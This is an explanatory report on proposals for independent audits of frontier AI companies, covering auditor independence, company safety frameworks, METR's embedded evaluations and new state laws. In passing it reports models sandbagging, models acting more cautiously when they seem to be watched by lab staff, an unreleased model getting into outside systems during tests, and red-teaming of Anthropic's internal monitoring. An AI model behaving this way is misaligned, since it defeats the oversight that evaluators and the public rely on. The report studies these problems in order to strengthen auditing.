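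### Conclusions that expire

The company in this example might update its model the day after the audit ends, so auditors would check some things more often than others. They might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major training run, a release or an incident. They would use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the public product.

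Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed the change. "Materially" is hard to define. Financial auditors can use a sum of money as their threshold, but there is no agreed equivalent for a change in an AI system's behaviour, which may be subtle or gradual.

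### Who pays the auditor

Much of this design is modeled on financial auditing, whose failures also provide its main warnings. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, for a client it badly wanted to keep. The scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, also showed the danger of an auditor relying on a few large clients.

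Brundage and his co-authors would keep auditing separate from consulting and stop audit firms from depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply here because there are so few frontier companies. If a firm's only clients were six of them, at least one would have to provide a sixth or more of its fees, or nearly 17 per cent. The firm could stay below the limit by also working for other kinds of client, or the profession could set a higher limit.

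Lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. At AAL-2 and above, people who move between AI companies and audit firms would face cooling-off periods. Because few people have the necessary skills, a recent employee might still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

Payment is the hardest problem. An auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report. At AAL-3, therefore, someone other than the audited company must pay. The money could come from insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. The paper does not choose between these options, although it calls for progress by the end of 2026. It describes insurers as natural clients for auditors, since they lose money when they misjudge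 a risk.

These rules go further than most of the field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how an AI system's parts fit together, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor would be.

A single grade can still hide a weakness in independence. If a company gave an auditor full access but also paid the auditor, the audit would meet AAL-3's standard for access but not for payment. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes reporting an auditor's impartiality separately from the evidence, which would make such a mismatch obvious.

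### An auditor of auditors

AVERI's proposed oversight board would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US board that inspects financial auditors. The new board could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion. Government would have final approval of the board's standards. To make the board harder for any one interest to control, several governments could appoint and remove its members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

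The PCAOB's record suggests that such a board would be of limited help. Its inspectors have repeatedly found financial auditors working through checklists in ways that could miss larger problems. A new board would also need legislation. Until then, Brundage and his co-authors would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on regular public reports about the quality of audits.

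### Box-ticking, secrecy and the role of government

When tests are fixed, companies have an incentive to aim for passing them instead of for safety. A developer could train its model to do well on a known set of questions without removing the underlying danger. The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit stable while the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep some of them private, and write down in advance what counts as a pass.

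But if every auditor uses different methods, companies can look for a lenient one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, so auditors are still far from having common standards.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on company premises and each see only part of the sensitive material. Auditors have secrets to protect too, because a company that saw their private tests could train a model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's information from the other, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result without revealing the data behind it, are still too slow for large models. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count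 the refusal against it.

Brundage and his co-authors want private organisations to conduct most audits under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new systems. They also do not want one institution to have too much power over AI, and think private auditors would make politically motivated investigations less likely. The British government is a partial counterexample on expertise, since its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator, has between 21 and 50.

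Oversight also requires expertise. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the parts of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Thirty-nine per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. The paper treats this mainly as an argument against self-certification, but it also shows a risk of private auditing. A government that cannot hire enough experts to audit AI companies may struggle to supervise the private auditors. The proposed board would offer high salaries partly for this reason.

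Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them before buying AI for health or defence. Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are already expected to give external evaluators free access for testing. Some people think this and parts of the EU's AI Act together imply a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

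### What became of the 2020 mechanisms

Most of the ten mechanisms from 2020 have a counterpart in the 2026 design, usually as something an auditor would use.

| 2020 mechanism | 2026 counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Frontier AI auditing | Graded audits of whole companies replace a task force on options |
| Red teaming | Adversarial testing | Auditors do it as part of their work |
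| Bias and safety bounties | Whistleblower bounties | The rewards go to people who expose concealment |
| Incident sharing | Access to incident records | Auditors see non-public reports |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs | The logs must withstand a dishonest company |
| Interpretability | Study of model internals | Auditors use it to look for sandbagging |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Confidential evaluations | The methods protect company secrets as well as personal data |
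| Secure hardware | Hardware attestation | Chips provide evidence about what they are running |
| High-precision compute measurement | Compute accounting | It covers the whole company and looks for hidden work |
| Computing power for academia | No direct counterpart | Auditors need computing power, and academics could train as auditors |

Compute accounting is the clearest case of continuity between the 2020 report and the 2026 design. Brundage and colleagues used the phrase in 2020, but they mainly wanted figures that were comparable across organisations. By 2026 the main purpose was to discover hidden work.

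Secure hardware has developed more slowly. The 2020 report cited an experiment that trained a small image-recognition model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 outside the enclave, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. The later trial with Anthropic used enclaves on Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, but the models were still small.

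The 2020 report treated fairness as a main topic alongside safety, security and privacy, whereas the 2026 paper focuses on safety and security. It mentions biased outputs as one example of unintended behaviour, but only where they could cause large-scale harm, and it places user privacy under information security. It also excludes companies that only use other developers' models, so a bank that adopts a biased lending tool would not be audited.

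## How the proposals fit the companies' own safety frameworks

An auditor needs a standard to judge a company by, and each of the leading AI companies has written its own safety framework. In Brundage's design, auditors would use these frameworks as one standard among several.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds. Each describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft. The company itself then decides whether it has done enough to go ahead.

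OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, The Decoder reported. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

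Some thresholds are hard to apply, such as Anthropic's for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. To check how close Anthropic is, an auditor would need details of its computing power and research methods, which AI companies guard closely. Anthropic has this information, yet it admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

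### What the frameworks say about outside review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and says it is working toward regular outside review. Its policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, though the Trust can also request a review.

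Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic's reasons for redacting include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept the risk low.

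OpenAI also chooses its outside testers. For its Astra model, it promised tests by government agencies and "select AI safety organizations". OpenAI says some experts probe a model directly and answer a survey about it, while others have reviewed its methods and evidence without running their own tests. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests.

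Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors. Outsiders usually can't tell whether those assessors are allowed to discuss their work.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. An auditor could have confirmed that from the dates. Anthropic's new policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing. Judging whether testing every six months is often enough is harder and can't be done from the dates. That judgment matters because a company can stay in compliance by loosening its own commitments.

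Brundage's auditors would address both questions because they would judge a company by the law and industry practice as well as its own policies. Brundage and his co-authors found that company frameworks fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse, unintended behaviour and emergent social harms. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. An auditor who used only that framework might not look at manipulation, whereas Brundage's design includes large-scale disinformation as a form of misuse.

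Vague promises make even the narrower check difficult. As of the end of 2025, outside assessors mostly measured what models could do and seldom confirmed companies' specific claims, partly because companies had made few that were specific enough. Brundage and his co-authors noted that the frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk and describe safeguards loosely.

An audit against a company's own rules can miss objections to a change in those rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did, while the new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important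 decisions. An auditor could find that Anthropic had fully followed the new policy and still not address that complaint.

Anthropic argues, much like the 2019 argument about companies A and B, that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. It therefore promises to do more when it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same. Outside audits of rivals could provide that confidence, so auditing is more useful under the new policy than under the old one.

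### Outside assessment in practice

Brundage and his co-authors surveyed third-party assessment as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and often had only days to work. Evaluators almost never saw training data or a model's internals. Companies sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. Contracts were usually confidential. Brundage and his co-authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and no outside testing of a Chinese model before release.

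The 2026 paper does describe some progress. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR saw an unredacted version and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The paper counts this review among the first audits at AAL-1. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the rating is not entirely independent.

METR then tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. This comes closer to Brundage's idea of looking beyond public products, though the assessment window lasted only a month.

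In October 2026 six METR staff began working inside Anthropic. They have company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

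OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 should lead to wider use of outside auditors. It calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to do so by 31 December, according to Reuters. But the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what counts as independence, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms.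 The criticism is still fair, because Brundage's design depends on the rules that the accord leaves out.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report and supporting evidence | Anthropic asked METR to do it | METR published its review and discussed redactions | AAL-1 (the paper's rating) |
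| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Most capable internal models and their reasoning | Companies chose to take part | Companies approved what METR disclosed | AAL-1 (unofficial) |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to that of staff who assess risk | Anthropic chose METR | No veto, but some redactions | AAL-2 (unofficial) |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | Depends on the agreed scope | OpenAI made the agreements | Independent, with redactions and possible delays | AAL-1 or AAL-2, depending on scope (unofficial) |
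| White House accord, due by 31 December 2026 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Too early to assign |

The unofficial levels are the writer's reading of the paper's criteria, not ratings by AVERI or the assessors. METR has unusually deep access at Anthropic, but AAL-3 would also require several auditors, payment from someone other than the company, and the ability to detect major undisclosed training runs.

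### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into duties.

| Measure | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 |
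| California SB 813 | A state agency convenes groups to set standards for auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may offer AI audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | Enacted in 2026, and a licensing bill may follow in early 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the riskiest models get outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors | Published in July 2025, voluntary to sign |
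| FRONTIER Act (US) | Licensed organisations would verify developers' safety | Proposed |

The details of the Illinois, Virginia and newer California laws come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of the laws. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors, while California is still working out who may conduct audits. If the Illinois requirement applies before there are good standards, companies could end up with the hurried, poor audits that Brundage has warned about.

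The laws also leave gaps in what auditors examine. In the 2026 paper's comparison, the EU code fully covers every risk category except emergent social harms, which it covers partly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act omit those harms and only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour.

Companies have started writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, some of which go beyond the law. An auditor who checks only the Frontier Governance Framework could miss a broken promise from the Preparedness Framework.

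### Criticisms of auditing in 2026

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be one because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic replies that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but these conditions don't address friendships or the fear of losing access.

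Working alongside staff may make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor who directs a consultancy, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, worried that auditors would make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. If he is right, keeping auditors at a distance would limit the access they need most. Edwards and Chiodo may both have a professional interest in how companies choose their auditors.

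The companies' power to redact is already affecting what the public can learn. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a subject close to the threshold that triggers outside review under Anthropic's policy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing the evidence might speed up the race that auditing is meant to calm. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but it also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. A second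 auditor with the same access, as Brundage's oversight board would allow, could test that judgment without publishing the evidence.

There may not be enough people to staff one auditor, let alone two. Brundage and his co-authors estimated that specialist evaluators employed only a few hundred people worldwide to work on frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which would mean a group of six could not do a full audit. Brundage would combine staff from several organisations and automate parts of the audit. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

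Even a well-staffed team may not have reliable methods. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. This is a problem for embedded evaluators, whom a model could easily mistake for staff. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples would reveal new problems before they cause harm, and told Krywko that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

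A good audit might also change nothing, because the company's leaders still decide whether to release a model. There is some evidence against this. Brundage and his co-authors point to problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. OpenAI dealt with gaps that outside reviewers found in its evidence. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. But the companies had good reason to welcome the help in all these cases, so they don't show what would happen if an auditor's finding meant delaying an important model. The White House accord would have an independent committee of the company's board oversee the response to such findings, but the auditor would still have no power to stop the release.
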